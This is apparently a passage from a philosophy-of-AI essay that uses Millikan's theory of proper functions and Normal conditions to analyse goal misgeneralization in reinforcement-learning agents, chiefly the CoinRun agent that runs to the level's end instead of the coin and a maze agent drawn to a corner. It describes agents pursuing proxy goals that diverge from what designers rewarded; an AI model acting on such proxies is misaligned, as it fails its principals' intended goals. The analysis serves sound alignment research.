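In a further experiment, the researchers computed the activations for a maze with and without cheese and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting it made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese, and often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding it made no difference. They made a similar vector for the top right-hand corner by comparing a maze whose path extended to the extreme corner with the original maze. Adding that vector drew the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the mouse away. If each vector simply set the strength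 of a goal, one would expect adding it to strengthen the goal and subtracting it to weaken the goal.

These experiments locate part of the mechanism for reaching the cheese, the behaviour the designers wanted. The misgeneralized behaviour is the tendency to go to the corner. Mini and colleagues identified a vector that strengthens this tendency, but they have not identified any channels for it.

### Inside the CoinRun network

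*Understanding RL Vision* describes a method for finding what a network trained on CoinRun detects. The method uses attribution to estimate how much each part of a hidden layer contributes to the critic's estimate of future reward, then reduces the many activations to a few features. Some of these features respond to particular objects in the game.

Langosco and colleagues tested the coin's influence on the critic more directly, using 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also mapped how sensitive the estimate was to each pixel. The wall at the end showed up at least as strongly as the coin, but they caution that such maps are hard to interpret and that the coin may still have had some influence.

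The actor behaved differently from the critic. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time. In a typical episode the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had usually been in training, so an agent that followed the critic would have stopped there or come back. The same training had taught the critic to value the wall instead of the coin, and the actor to move right instead of seeking the coin. Examining the critic is therefore not enough to identify the actor's goal.

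### Did the same parts work in the same way after the shift?

Moving the cheese or the coin doesn't change an agent's parameters, but it may change what the agent's components do. A new input can deactivate one circuit and activate another, and the agent may still look competent.

Geiger and colleagues offer a way to make this question exact. Let *L* be the network and *H* a simple causal model of it, for instance one in which the location of the cheese determines the direction of movement. Let *τ* translate states of the network into states of the model, and let *ω* translate interventions on the network into interventions on the model. The model is an accurate abstraction of the network if, for every intervention *i* in the relevant set,

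*τ*(Run(*L*<sub>*i*</sub>)) = Run(*H*<sub>*ω*(*i*)</sub>).

Run gives the resulting state. Intervening on the network and then translating the result should give the same answer as translating the intervention and applying it to the model. When Mini and colleagues insert activations from another maze, the corresponding intervention on the model is to change the location of the cheese.

In the version of the theory that they use for neural networks, Geiger and colleagues limit interventions to values that the network's possible inputs can produce. A model could therefore be accurate for training mazes and inaccurate for a wider set. Showing that a component works the same way after a shift would require testing the same model, with the same translations, on both sets of mazes. Mini and colleagues compare mazes with the cheese in the same place and in different places, but they don't report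 separate figures for training mazes and shifted ones.

The eleven channels tracked the cheese even in places where it had never been during training, so detection of the cheese extended beyond the training distribution. But the mouse did not always pursue the cheese when it was detected. Inserting activations from a maze with the cheese near the top right-hand corner sent the mouse to that location. When the inserted activations came from a maze with the cheese far from the corner, the mouse ignored the indicated location, much as it often ignores distant cheese.

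Mini and colleagues also made edits of a fixed strength to seven of the channels, in mazes without cheese. The edits raised the probability of reaching the target at every distance from the path to the corner, but the mouse was less likely to reach targets farther from that path. Since the strength of the edit was constant, at least some of this decline must arise later in the network, though the channels may also produce a weaker signal for distant cheese. The signal seems to have its usual effect on the mouse, but something else outweighs it. That would fit a network in which a working cheese detector competes with a tendency to go to the corner, but the experiments do not identify what outweighs the signal.

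Pixel maps from Langosco and colleagues allow a more direct comparison for the CoinRun critic. The end wall had a large influence on the critic's estimate in both the training levels and the altered ones, which suggests that the critic relied on much the same evidence after the coin moved. But the actor chooses the moves, and Langosco and colleagues' evidence about the actor is behavioural.

Similar behaviour in training is a poor guide to which components an agent uses. Before Ramanauskas and Şimşek changed the objects, agents that apparently used the red grid reached the yellow line as well as agents that apparently used the green one. Findings about one network may also not apply to another trained by the same procedure. Mini and colleagues found that roughly the same distances predicted the behaviour of more than a dozen mouse agents, but they traced the eleven channels in only one.

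## Was the component's function to reach the coin or to move right?

Each function has its own Normal conditions, so we have to determine a component's function before asking whether any of those conditions was missing.

Suppose a component of the CoinRun network drives the agent to the right, and training kept it because it helped the agent earn reward. If parts of networks can have functions at all, Goldstein and Levinstein would look for this one's function in its contribution to the training score. But we could describe that contribution as moving the agent to the right, bringing it to the coin, or doing what the designers wanted. Once the coin is somewhere else, whether the component is still performing its function depends on which description we use.

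| Proposed function | Performed with the coin elsewhere? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Move the agent to the right | Yes | No Normal condition is missing |
| Bring the agent to the coin | Only if the agent runs into it | The component is the same as before, but a condition of its past success may be missing |
| Do what the designers wanted | Only if the agent runs into the coin | The agent falls short of their purpose |

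### What the designers wanted and what earned the reward

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced CoinRun to test how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels, states that the goal in every level is to "collect the single coin that lies at the end of the level". This description mentions both the coin and its location, so it leaves open what an agent should do when the coin is somewhere else. Langosco and colleagues took the coin to be what mattered, and their reading is supported by the fact that agents were rewarded only for collecting it.

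The designers' purpose and the reward agree here, but they could differ. If a programmer had mistakenly attached the reward to the end wall, training would have favoured whatever brought the agent to the wall, even though the designers still wanted the coin. A component's history depends on the reward given in training, not the one the designers intended.

The designers' purpose also applies to the whole agent rather than to its parts. Judged by that purpose, an agent that ignores displaced coins is like a tool with a flaw that its makers' tests could not reveal. The component's two candidate functions are moving right and reaching the coin.

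### Flies or small dark things?

Philosophers have long argued over a similar choice about frogs. The neurophysiologist Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues found fibres in the frog's visual system that respond best when a small dark object enters their field, stops, and then moves about intermittently. Changes in the lighting don't affect the response, and a moving background alone doesn't produce it. *A system for detecting an accessible bug* reproduces a passage in which the researchers say they were tempted to call such fibres "bug perceivers".

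The philosopher Jerry Fodor used the two descriptions to object to theories that explain what a mental state represents by its function. Papineau (2016) recounts in *Teleosemantics* that Fodor asked why the frog's state should represent flying insects rather than small, black, moving things, since a healthy frog snaps at either. The same choice arises for a component's function, even if the component represents nothing. The frog responds to small dark things but lives on insects, much as the agent may head for the end of the level even though only the coin earns reward.

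Millikan's answer starts from what the users of the signal need. The frog does not benefit when the mechanism that flicks its tongue catches a speck of dirt. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan rejects both "black speck" and "shadow crossing the retina" as accounts of the signal's content, because neither is directly involved in how a flick of the tongue leads to the next generation of frogs. She leaves it vague whether the content concerns a fly, nutrition for a frog, or certain protein molecules, and doubts that any principle could settle how abstract the description should be.

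Papineau worries that her answer leads further than she wants. A caught insect is useless unless the frog swallows it, a swallowed insect is useless unless it yields nutrients, and nutrients are useless unless they help the frog reproduce. By this reasoning, the signal could just as well indicate a "reproduction enhancer". Papineau avoids this conclusion with an idea from Karen Neander. A component's *specific* function is the most immediate effect it is supposed to have, at the level of analysis where the component still appears as a single unit. The prey-catching system's specific function is to catch insects, so if the stomach then fails to digest them, the prey-catching system has not malfunctioned. Papineau had previously thought the frog's signal was indeterminate, but this idea changed his mind.

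Neander concluded that the signal represents a small, black thing. She looks at what the detector has the function of responding to, rather than what the rest of the frog gains from the response. Papineau thinks she concluded this by assuming that a trait in a healthy animal cannot malfunction just because the environment is unhelpful. On that assumption, a healthy frog that snaps at a passing speck of mud has made no mistake, so its signal can't have meant "fly". Millikan rejects the assumption, at least if "malfunction" covers every failure to perform a function, because she holds that a sound item can fail when a Normal condition is missing. Egan writes in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science* that Neander's later book restricts her theory to low-level, non-conceptual cognition. A game-playing network arguably has only that kind of cognition.

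Suppose a component responds to the end wall and makes the agent head for it. On Neander's approach, its function is to respond to end walls. It still does so after the coin has moved, so no condition is missing. On Millikan's approach, the conditions include whatever the rest of the network needed from the response to earn reward. It needed a coin, and the coin is no longer by the wall. The two philosophers could therefore agree on every fact about the network and still disagree about whether a condition was missing.

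An example that Papineau takes from Paul Pietroski makes Millikan's approach look less attractive. The kimu are imaginary creatures that the snorf hunt at dawn. A mutation makes one kimu notice red things and approach them, so it climbs hills to see the sunrise. The snorf can't easily follow it there, and the trait spreads. On Millikan's user-based approach, the kimu's new state represents something like "free of snorf", because approaching red things is otherwise a waste of time, but it seems natural to say that the state represents red.

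Papineau replies that the right reading depends on what else the state does. If it only triggers this one escape, "free of snorf" is a reasonable reading, but if the same visual system also guides the kimu to apples and away from blood, "red" fits better. A wall detector in the CoinRun network might likewise only draw the agent towards where coins had been. But if its output also helped the agent time its jumps, there would be good reason to call it a wall detector even on a user-based theory.

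The argument about frogs continues. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga argues that existing accounts fail to solve the problem and offers an alternative based on explanation. *How Frogs See the World* (2012) proposes an empirical test of the rival theories because intuitions about frogs are unreliable.

### Selection for one of two inseparable properties

Fodor also doubted that natural selection could distinguish between properties that always occur together. As Cappelen and Dever present the objection, if all and only flies were small, dark flying things, then detecting flies and detecting small, dark flying things would seem to be the same biological function. In CoinRun training, moving right and moving toward the coin almost always coincided, because the coin was always at the end of the level.

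The standard reply uses a distinction from Elliott Sober between selection *of* a thing and selection *for* a property. Sober illustrates it with a toy in which balls drop through holes of different sizes. If all the smallest balls are green, the toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small, since their colour doesn't affect whether they fit through the holes. Millikan adopts this distinction and requires selection *for* a trait's effect.

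It is often hard to find out which property of a trait caused evolution to favour it. In CoinRun, anyone can find out by reading the program, which gives the reward for touching the coin and not for touching the wall. Training therefore favoured the component for bringing the agent to the coin, even though no training level separated the coin from the wall.

This reply works, but its consequences are odd. Imagine a second version of the game that rewards the agent for reaching the end of the level, at exactly the moments when the original rewards it for reaching the coin. With the same levels and random seed, training would use the same pictures and rewards and produce exactly the same weights. Yet a component in the first network would have the function of reaching the coin, while the identical component in the second would have the function of reaching the end. If someone then moved the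 coin, the networks would behave identically, but only the first network's component would fail to perform its function. Millikan can accept this, as she accepts that the accidental double of a person has no proper functions.

Sober's distinction also leaves part of the question open, because it identifies the *effect* for which training kept the component but not the feature of the screen that the component uses to produce that effect.

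### Near and remote functions

Millikan would not accept that the component's function must be either to move right or to reach the coin. In *Biofunctions*, she describes functions as coming in series from near to remote, and the component's series would be roughly:

move right → arrive at the end → touch the coin → earn reward.

Moving right helped the agent reach the coin, and training strengthened the component because the agent reached it. The component can therefore have both functions: to move the agent right and, by doing so, to get it to the coin. When the coin is elsewhere, the component still moves the agent right but may fail to get it to the coin. Only the second function can lack a Normal condition because the coin is not in its usual place.

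The Normal condition is that the coin lies on the agent's route. The coin's position at the end of the level is an unnecessary detail, like the strength of gravity for the balance organs. Functions and their explanations should be as general as possible, which is why Sober's thick-skinned flies have skins for insulation rather than for protection from heat. In CoinRun, running right brings the agent into contact with whatever lies along its route, which explains equally well how it reached coins at the end and how it reaches a coin halfway along. The condition held in the many altered levels where the agent picked up the coin on its way. It was missing where the coin lay off the route, such as behind a wall or on a platform that the agent passed underneath.

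This assumes that the component works by moving right. If it worked by locating the coin and steering towards it, it would have a relational function, like the mechanism of the bee's dance, and a coin in a new place would be a new input to the same rule. We would then need another explanation for why it ignores such a coin, such as interference from a different component.

One could apply the requirement of generality to the coin and say that the component's function is to bring the agent to whatever is at the end. Coins would then be as incidental as heat is for the flies. This describes the nearer function well, but the component still has the remoter one, because reaching the end would have earned no reward without a coin there, just as insulation would not have helped the flies without a dangerous temperature.

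Kingsbury gives another example with the same structure. A desire for something sweet has led people to eat sweet things and so take in sugar. In the environment where the desire evolved, all sweet things contained sugar, and the sugar, not the taste, helped people survive. Someone who eats a sugarless sweet gets what they wanted but no sugar. Kingsbury blames this failure on the environment rather than the desire.

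Millikan still holds that the desire is for sweetness, not sugar. The mechanisms that use the desire as a representation are those that reason and act, which combine it with beliefs about what is sweet and where to find it. If the CoinRun agent had a desire-like state that it used in this way, one could say that it wanted to reach the end of the level, did so, and failed only at the more remote function of reaching the coin. But an agent may have no such state. Papineau denies that frogs do, because they use separate visual channels to snap at prey, avoid obstacles and escape threats, and surgical damage can disrupt one of these abilities without the others.

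His specific functions don't settle the question for CoinRun either. A small circuit's most immediate effect may be to press "right", while the whole steering system's may be to reach the coin, so the answer depends on how researchers divide up the network.

### Following a rule and merely conforming to it

*Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (Millikan, 1990) discusses a puzzle very like the one about training. Someone who has never added 68 and 57 should answer 125. But all the sums this person has done so far also fit "quus", an invented operation that agrees with addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. The puzzle is what makes it true that the person meant plus and not quus. Past answers fit both, so they can't settle it. The person's dispositions can't settle it either, because people are disposed to make mistakes, and a mistake is a departure from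 the rule they meant to follow.

Millikan's answer is that following a rule requires a purpose, and that the most basic purposes are biological functions. Her example is the male hoverfly, which hovers in one spot and darts after passing females. It doesn't chase the female but turns so as to intercept her. If *α* is the angle of her image from the centre of his retina in degrees, and *ω* is the image's velocity in degrees per second, then he turns by

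*α* − *ω*/10 ± 180°.

An image at 60° that moves at 100° per second calls for a turn of 60 − 10 − 180 = −130, or 130° to the other side. The formula leads to interception because females are about the same size, so males first see them at about 0.7 metres, and because females fly at about 8 metres per second. The male accelerates at a fairly constant 30 to 35 metres per second squared. He follows the same rule when he sees a pebble or a distant bird.

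Several rules fit some or all of what he does, and Millikan asks which of them help explain why hoverflies are there.

| Rule for the hoverfly | A counterpart in CoinRun | One of its purposes, by Millikan's reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| Turn by the formula | Go right when the screen looks a certain way | Yes |
| If you see a female, catch her | Reach the coin | Yes |
| Dart after anything that covers about half a degree of the retina | Go to the end of every level, coin or no coin | No |
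| Turn by the formula, except for images moving one way at 500° to 510° per second | Reach the coin if it is at the end, and otherwise ignore it | No |

Although the male hoverfly very reliably darts after anything of the right size, he is not at all reliable at catching females, and only the catches led to descendants. When he pursues a bird, he is following the formula, and his behavior merely coincides with the rule about darting after everything. Similarly, an agent that runs past a displaced coin would be following the rule about going right, and its behavior would only coincide with the rule about going to the end regardless of coins.

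The comparison is imperfect because male hoverflies chased birds and pebbles and gained nothing by it, whereas the CoinRun agent found a coin every time it reached the end of a training level. Its successes therefore can't exclude the rule "go to the end, whether or not a coin is there" in the way that the hoverflies' successes exclude "chase everything".

Millikan has another argument that doesn't need such a record. Suppose no female had ever approached in a way that made her image move at 500° to 510° per second in the relevant direction. A formula that made an exception for those speeds would then fit every past success. Millikan still denies that males have the purpose of following it, because their success can be explained just as well without the exception. Similarly, her coat keeps her warm because it has a fur lining, not because it has a fur lining and is red. She gives the same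 answer even if hoverflies have a blind spot at those speeds, so that the formula with the exception matches their actual dispositions, because failing to respond at those speeds never helped a male reproduce.

This argument rules out "reach the coin if it is at the end, and otherwise ignore it". The agent may behave that way, but ignoring coins never earned it any reward. The argument is less helpful for choosing between "reach the coin" and "reach the end", because neither is the other plus an exception. Millikan acknowledges assuming a difference between natural and artificial properties, but a coin and the end of a level are equally natural. Choosing between them requires looking at what triggered the reward.

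Hoverflies inherit their rule, but animals can also learn rules. A rat that falls ill soon after eating soap will avoid anything that tastes like soap, but not food that only looks like it or the place where it ate. Millikan holds that avoiding the taste of soap then becomes one of the rat's biological purposes, even if an infection caused the illness. In that case, the rat has still learned the way its ancestors did, but its rule doesn't protect it from poison. Similarly, training could give the agent a disposition to go right that is sound even though it no longer leads to coins.

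The comparison fails in one respect, because evolution gave rats a mechanism that singles out taste, while nobody designed the training algorithm to prefer positions to objects. Langosco and colleagues do suggest, however, that reaching the end was easier for the agent to learn than reaching the coin.

### A rule or a list

Some mechanisms, like Millikan's adding machine that stores a chart of sums, have no rule to extend to new cases. Shea (2013) makes a similar point in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement* by imagining two codes that bees could use for the distance to nectar.

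| Waggles in the dance | Systematic code | Arbitrary code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 m | 75 m |
| 2 | 150 m | 300 m |
| 3 | 100 m | 60 m |
| 4 | 75 m | 150 m |
| 5 | 60 m | 100 m |

Either code would work if the watching bees reacted accordingly. In the systematic code, the distance is 300 metres divided by the number of waggles. If a single mechanism produces this pattern, a dance with six waggles means 50 metres even if no bee has ever danced it. In the arbitrary code, six waggles mean nothing. Shea accepts that a list can give a mechanism a relational function, but only for the cases on the list.

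The CoinRun agent can run and jump through levels it has never seen, so it isn't using a lookup table for those skills. In training, however, the coin was always at the end of the level. A mechanism that locates coins and one that moves right would both succeed there, but only the first would generalize to other coin positions.

### What training left open

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* calls a level "distinguishing" if the intended goal and a substitute for it require different behaviour. In its two cheese games, every training method produced agents that scored well on non-distinguishing levels, including agents that did badly on distinguishing ones. In the original CoinRun experiment, all the training levels were non-distinguishing, so success on them is no evidence about which feature the agent used.

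Much of this uncertainty concerns evidence. Millikan warns that "indeterminate evidence for history is not indeterminate history". Whether a component responds to the coin or to the wall may have a definite answer, and researchers could find it by showing the network one without the other.

Sometimes, though, the answer may be "both". Let *c* be 1 when the coin is in view and 0 otherwise, let *w* be the same for the end wall, and suppose that a component's response is

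*r* = *ac* + *bw*.

In a simplified version of the training levels, *c* and *w* are always equal, so only the sum *a* + *b* affects the result. Gradient descent changes *a* and *b* by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them never changes. Suppose the best response at the end of a level is 1, and the random starting values are *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.3. Training raises each by 0.3, to 0.4 and 0.6. After the coin moves, the component responds with 0.4 to a coin alone and 0.6 to a wall alone.

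Nothing the component did in training explains why it responds more strongly to the wall. Training favoured the sum of its weights on the coin and the wall, and chance determined how that sum was split between them. Weight decay would make the two weights more equal, but that would not make the component any more of a coin detector. In a real network the coin and the wall differ in size and appearance, so training would probably favour one over the other, but again not because responding to it earned more reward.

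For such a component, a theory like Neander's gives no good reason to choose between "coin" and "wall". Millikan can still say that its more remote function was to bring the agent to the coin, but she should allow that what it detects is equivocal. She already describes something similar in human vision. A stereoscope shows each eye a different picture, and the viewer sees a single object that is equivocal between the two. The eyes evolved where both nearly always faced the same scene, so the question of which picture the viewer sees did not arise until stereoscopes removed that condition.

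Training levels that separate the coin from the wall would remove the ambiguity. If the correct response is 1 to a coin without a wall and 0 to a wall without a coin, gradient descent pushes *a* towards 1 and *b* towards 0. Consistent with this, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in a small share of levels greatly reduced misgeneralization. With such levels in training, the component's history would include cases where responding to the wall alone made the agent do worse, so its function would be to detect the coin on both Neander's approach and Millikan's.

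## Is goal misgeneralization Normal working in abnormal conditions?

If one of a component's functions was to bring the agent to the coin, we can explain its failure in the altered levels without supposing that anything in the network is broken. In one of Millikan's examples, a sound outboard motor won't start because there is no petrol in the tank. She follows Philip Pettit in calling such accounts "normalizing explanations". They relate an event to the way a system performs its function, and they often cite something the system needed and didn't have. In another of her examples, an animal has the wrong coat for the season because it has been living indoors, where its detectors of approaching winter fail.

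### The argument and its premises

Let *K* be a component of the CoinRun network that drives the agent to the right. The explanation of its failure has four premises:

1. Training kept *K* because *K* brought the agent to the coin.
2. *K* had this effect only when the coin lay on the agent's route.
3. In the altered levels, *K* has the same make-up as before and works in the same way.
4. In some of those levels, the coin lies off the route.

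It follows that *K* fails to perform one of its functions in those levels, although it is not malformed. This step depends on two philosophical assumptions: that a component has a function if training kept it for an effect, and that it is malformed only if its make-up differs from that of the versions that performed the function. The premises are all empirical, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

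If *K* exists, the claim that training kept it for reaching the coin has good support, since nothing else in the game brought a reward. But the CoinRun experiments did not isolate such a component in the actor. A researcher with a candidate might remove it to see what difference it makes. Millikan points out that if we try to find out whether human shoulders serve to keep clothes from falling off by imagining people without shoulders, we have to decide what they would have instead. A researcher who removes a component likewise has to replace it with something, such as zeros, its average activity or its activity in another level, and the results may differ. The training algorithm made a more definite comparison, because at each step it estimated how the reward would change if *K* were slightly stronger or weaker.

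We can tell from the rules of the game that *K* succeeded only when the coin lay on the route, since the agent has to touch the coin to collect it. In other systems, finding the conditions for success would take investigation. For example, a component of a credit-scoring network may have relied on facts about customers that nobody recorded.

Moving the coin doesn't change the parameters, so *K* certainly has the same make-up as before. The claim that *K* also works in the same way has the least direct support of any in the argument, because a different circuit may have taken over.

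It is easy to check whether the coin lies off the route, but one has to identify the route without reference to the coin. Otherwise "the coin lay off the route" would only mean that the agent missed it. Langosco and colleagues used an invisible coin as a baseline, which suggests how to do this, because an agent that can't see the coin takes the route it would have taken anyway.

The argument also fits three of the other agents, provided that their networks contain components with the right history.

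| What the agent does | What made this useful in training | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Collects every key | There was a chest for each key | There are twice as many keys as chests |
| Follows its partner around the spheres | The partner knew the correct order | The partner visits them in a wrong order |
| Collects shields | Monsters were nearly always about | The agent has destroyed all the monsters |

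The agent that follows a bad partner is much like a worker bee that follows a damaged dancer. The shield case is more unusual. Millikan observes that organisms regularly supply many of the conditions their own parts need, as when the blood brings oxygen to the organs. The shield agent instead removes the condition that made shields worth having by defeating the monsters.

The argument has much less evidence to support it in the case of Gopher's needless question, because Shah and colleagues did not trace how the behavior arose in training.

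### New textures and moved coins

A level can be unfamiliar without lacking any Normal condition. Suppose an artist repaints the platforms, monsters and background with textures that never appeared in training. The textures can be familiar or new, and the coin can be at the end as usual or on a ledge off the agent's route, so there are four kinds of level to compare. The CoinRun experiments concerned the coin's position, so the verdicts on new textures are predictions.

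The first kind of statistical test examines one feature at a time. Suppose that training levels were between 41 and 60 squares long, with every length equally common, and that the coin was always on the last square. A coin on square 45 and an end wall at square 60 are then both quite typical, each with a probability of 1/20. A test that checked the coin, the wall and the textures separately would not flag a level with familiar textures, a coin on square 45 and a wall at square 60, but it would flag a repainted level with the coin in its usual place. For *K*, it should flag the first level and not the second.

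A better model would assign probabilities to whole arrangements. If the positions of the coin and the wall were independent, this combination would have a probability of 1/400. But it never occurred in training, so such a model would flag it. To be useful, though, the model must also assign some probability to things that never occurred, or it couldn't rank them by how surprising they are. Suppose it assigns 0.01 to new textures and 0.01 to a coin that isn't at the end, and treats the two as independent.

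| Textures | Coin | Probability under the joint model | Is the coin on the route? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | At the end | 0.9801 | Yes |
| New | At the end | 0.0099 | Yes |
| Familiar | Moved to the ledge | 0.0099 | No |
| New | Moved to the ledge | 0.0001 | No |

The repainted level and the level with the moved coin have exactly the same probability in the model. Both are rare, but only moving the coin prevents *K* from bringing the agent to it. Even if we changed the figures to make the moved coin rarer than the new textures, its rarity wouldn't explain why moving it matters. It matters because *K* works by running the agent into whatever lies on its route, and the colour of the platforms has no part in that explanation.

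New textures could still disrupt other components. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents apparently found objects through a single colour grid. If the CoinRun agent finds the edges of platforms in a similar way, some colours could make those edges vanish from the grid it uses. A Normal condition for jumping would then be missing, and the agent might fall into a pit even with the coin in its usual place. A repainted level is atypical by definition, but whether it lacks a Normal condition depends on how the agent sees.

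### Obstacle avoidance and lucky contacts

The components that get the agent past pits and monsters rely on monsters moving as they did in training, jumps carrying the agent as high as before, and the agent being able to see what is ahead. Moving the coin changes none of these conditions, so the components still perform their nearest function, getting the agent past obstacles, in the Normal way. Training also kept them because they helped the agent reach the coin, which it could not do if it died on the way. They fail at this more remote function whenever *K* fails.

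Langosco and colleagues name two prerequisites for goal misgeneralization that fit this description. The training environment must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and there must be a proxy, a substitute goal that correlates with the intended one in training but not later. In Millikan's terms, because the levels varied, the explanation of how the agent jumps also covers layouts it has never seen. The explanation of how it reached coins still depended on one fact that never varied in training. Langosco and colleagues regard the two prerequisites as necessary but not sufficient, because a network trained under both could still learn to seek coins.

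An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit a displaced coin anyway, for example when it jumps to avoid a monster and strikes a coin overhead. This resembles Millikan's example of a man who chases a wild turkey and happens to find a honey tree. He gets food as a result of hunting, but not in the way that hunting provides it. Likewise, the jumping component helps the agent reach the coin by accident.

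A coin that lies in the agent's path is harder to classify. The most proximate Normal explanation requires only that the coin be on the route, and it is. A less proximate explanation also covers how coins came to be on the route. The game put every coin at the end, where every complete run arrives. When a program scatters coins at random instead, one lies on the agent's route only by luck. On this fuller explanation, the agent's contact with the coin is accidental too, like that of the bees that come across nectar on the way to an empty spot.

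Luck can't explain every contact, though, since even the agent trained with every coin at the end of the level hit visible coins more often than invisible ones. The network probably responds to coins a little.

### Evolutionary mismatch

Biologists and psychologists call it "evolutionary mismatch" when an organism's environment differs in some important way from the one its ancestors adapted to. A squirrel that zigzags in front of a car is an example. Its legs and nerves are healthy, and it zigzags as skilfully as its ancestors did in front of predators.

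Under the functional definition in *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* (Cofnas, 2016), an environment is mismatched when it departs from ancestral conditions in a way that prevents a trait from producing the effect selection favoured it for, or makes the trait worse at producing it. Novelty alone doesn't create a mismatch. For example, nectar may lie in a direction where it has never been before, but the environment isn't mismatched as long as the bees' dances still lead to it.

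Cofnas distinguishes four ways this can happen:

- A trait fails to develop properly, as when the drug thalidomide reaches a child in the womb and stunts its arms.
- A trait develops but no longer works. Pale, speckled peppered moths matched the lichen on English trees until factory pollution killed the lichen and exposed the dark bark.
- An organism misrepresents its surroundings because a cue it relies on has become attached to the wrong thing.
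- An organism represents its surroundings correctly, but its response no longer achieves its purpose.

His example of a misplaced cue, which he takes from the philosopher Fred Dretske, is the closest to CoinRun. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets and need the low-oxygen water below the surface. In the northern hemisphere, the pull towards magnetic north also points downwards, so bacteria there survive by following it. Southern species have reversed magnets. If someone moved a northern bacterium to the southern hemisphere, its magnets and swimming would still work properly, but it would swim up into the oxygen-rich water that its ancestors avoided.

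If *K* responds to the scenery near the end of a level, it is like the displaced bacterium, because the scenery is no longer a reliable sign of the coin. But if *K* drives the agent to the right whatever is on the screen, it doesn't rely on a cue that could become unreliable. It is then more like the moth's colouring, which stopped being useful when the trees changed. A researcher would have to know what *K* responds to before choosing between the comparisons.

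Cofnas also discusses a housecat that gets treats for shaking hands. He argues that its learning mechanism fails to perform its function, because selection favoured that mechanism for connecting hunger with hunting, and the cat has connected hunger with a trick. Millikan would probably describe the mechanism's function more generally. In her view, a dog that brings its master the newspaper for a reward is using its mouth for an ordinary function, carrying things, which its experience has adapted to newspapers. By the same reasoning, a cat that learns whatever gets it fed is using its learning mechanism as its ancestors did. Whether an environment is mismatched therefore depends partly on how generally one describes the function, as with "reach the coin" and "move right".

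*Biological Criteria of Disease* (2017), by John Matthewson and Paul Griffiths, widens the question from functions to anything that can go wrong for an organism. According to the paper, biology recognizes two sources of normativity, which yield four ways of going wrong. In *Biological normativity*, Veit (2021) identifies the two sources as a trait's evolutionary history and the organism's prospects of leaving descendants, and defends the scheme against its critics. The table gives Veit's account of Matthewson and Griffiths's examples and adds a CoinRun counterpart to each.

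| What goes wrong | Example from biology | Counterpart in CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| A mechanism fails | Mice with faulty receptors for leptin, a hormone that controls hunger, become obese | A memory fault changes the network's weights |
| The environment is "abNormal" | Male glow-worms cannot find mates among the bright lights of human settlements | The coin lies off the route |
| The environment is inhospitable | A monkey flower on poor ground flowers early and makes few seeds | A level of the usual kind has an exceptionally hard jump |
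| A heuristic fails | A water flea is born with costly spikes, but few predators appear | Training settles on "go right", and the coin later moves |

Matthewson and Griffiths borrow the idea of an abNormal environment from Millikan, and the displaced coin fits it well. The monkey flower differs because its ancestors often grew on poor ground, and the species copes by flowering early.

The displaced-coin case also fits the description of a failed heuristic. People born in cold climates develop fewer sweat glands, and may suffer for it if they later move somewhere hot. Matthewson and Griffiths call this a "good bet" that turned out badly. Training similarly fitted the CoinRun agent to levels in which going right always led to the coin. This description is compatible with Normal working in abnormal conditions, because the failed heuristic belongs to the training procedure, which produced a component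 suited to those levels, while the Normal working belongs to the component, which then operated in surroundings that those levels had not covered.

*Stranger in a strange land* defines mismatch differently, as the difference between an organism's actual environment and the one that would maximize its fitness. This definition seems less helpful for CoinRun. The best possible level for the agent would have no monsters and a coin right beside the start, so nearly every training level would already count as mismatched.

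### Corrupted weights

Suppose the coin is at the end and the textures are familiar, but a memory fault has altered some of the weights in *K*, and the agent turns round and runs left. Everything in the explanation of *K*'s past success is present except *K*'s structure. *K* is now malformed, and the argument above doesn't apply because *K*'s make-up has changed.

An engineer could distinguish this case from the displaced-coin case by restoring one thing at a time. If *K* is sound, putting the coin back on the route is enough to make the agent collect it. If *K* is corrupted, putting the coin back doesn't help, but reloading the original weights does. If both the coin and the weights have changed, the engineer has to restore both.

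Behaviour alone may not reveal the difference. Suppose again that a component's response is *r* = *ac* + *bw*, where *c* indicates a coin and *w* the end wall. One network trained on levels that rewarded the coin and separated it from the wall, which gave it *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. A fault then changed these values to *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. A second network has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1 because it trained on levels that rewarded reaching the wall. The two components now respond identically to every input, but the first is malformed and the second is not. Comparing only their current weights would not reveal this either.

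A component's weights can change without the component becoming malformed. To save memory, engineers often round a network's weights to fewer digits, which alters nearly all of them. A Normal explanation includes only as much of a component's structure as is needed to deduce the effect, so if the rounded weights still bring about the effect in the same way, the component is not malformed. The amount of alteration this allows differs from one component to another.

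A missing condition can also lead to a malformation. Fagerberg (2024), in *A Domino Theory of Disease*, gives the example of a fish out of water. At first its brain only lacks oxygen, but this soon damages the tissue, and then putting the fish back in water doesn't cure it. This can't happen to an agent whose parameters stay fixed, but if the agent keeps learning in the altered levels, its experience there changes its weights, and it may fail even after someone returns the coin to the end.

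### Does this excuse every failure?

One might object that we can always find a missing condition to blame. Millikan remarks, in an argument against one kind of psychological law, that anything can bring about anything if one adds special enough circumstances. For example, the corrupted component that runs to the left would reach the coin if somebody mirrored the level, so a defender could claim that the component is sound and merely lacks a mirrored level.

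Millikan's definition rules out this defence, because a Normal condition has to come from an explanation of how earlier versions succeeded, and none of them succeeded in a mirrored level by running left. A more serious form of the objection is that the definition alone implies a missing condition whenever the effect doesn't occur after a pure distribution shift. In a Normal explanation, the effect follows from the structure and the conditions, so if it doesn't occur, one of them must be different. A pure distribution shift leaves the structure unchanged, so the difference must be in the conditions.

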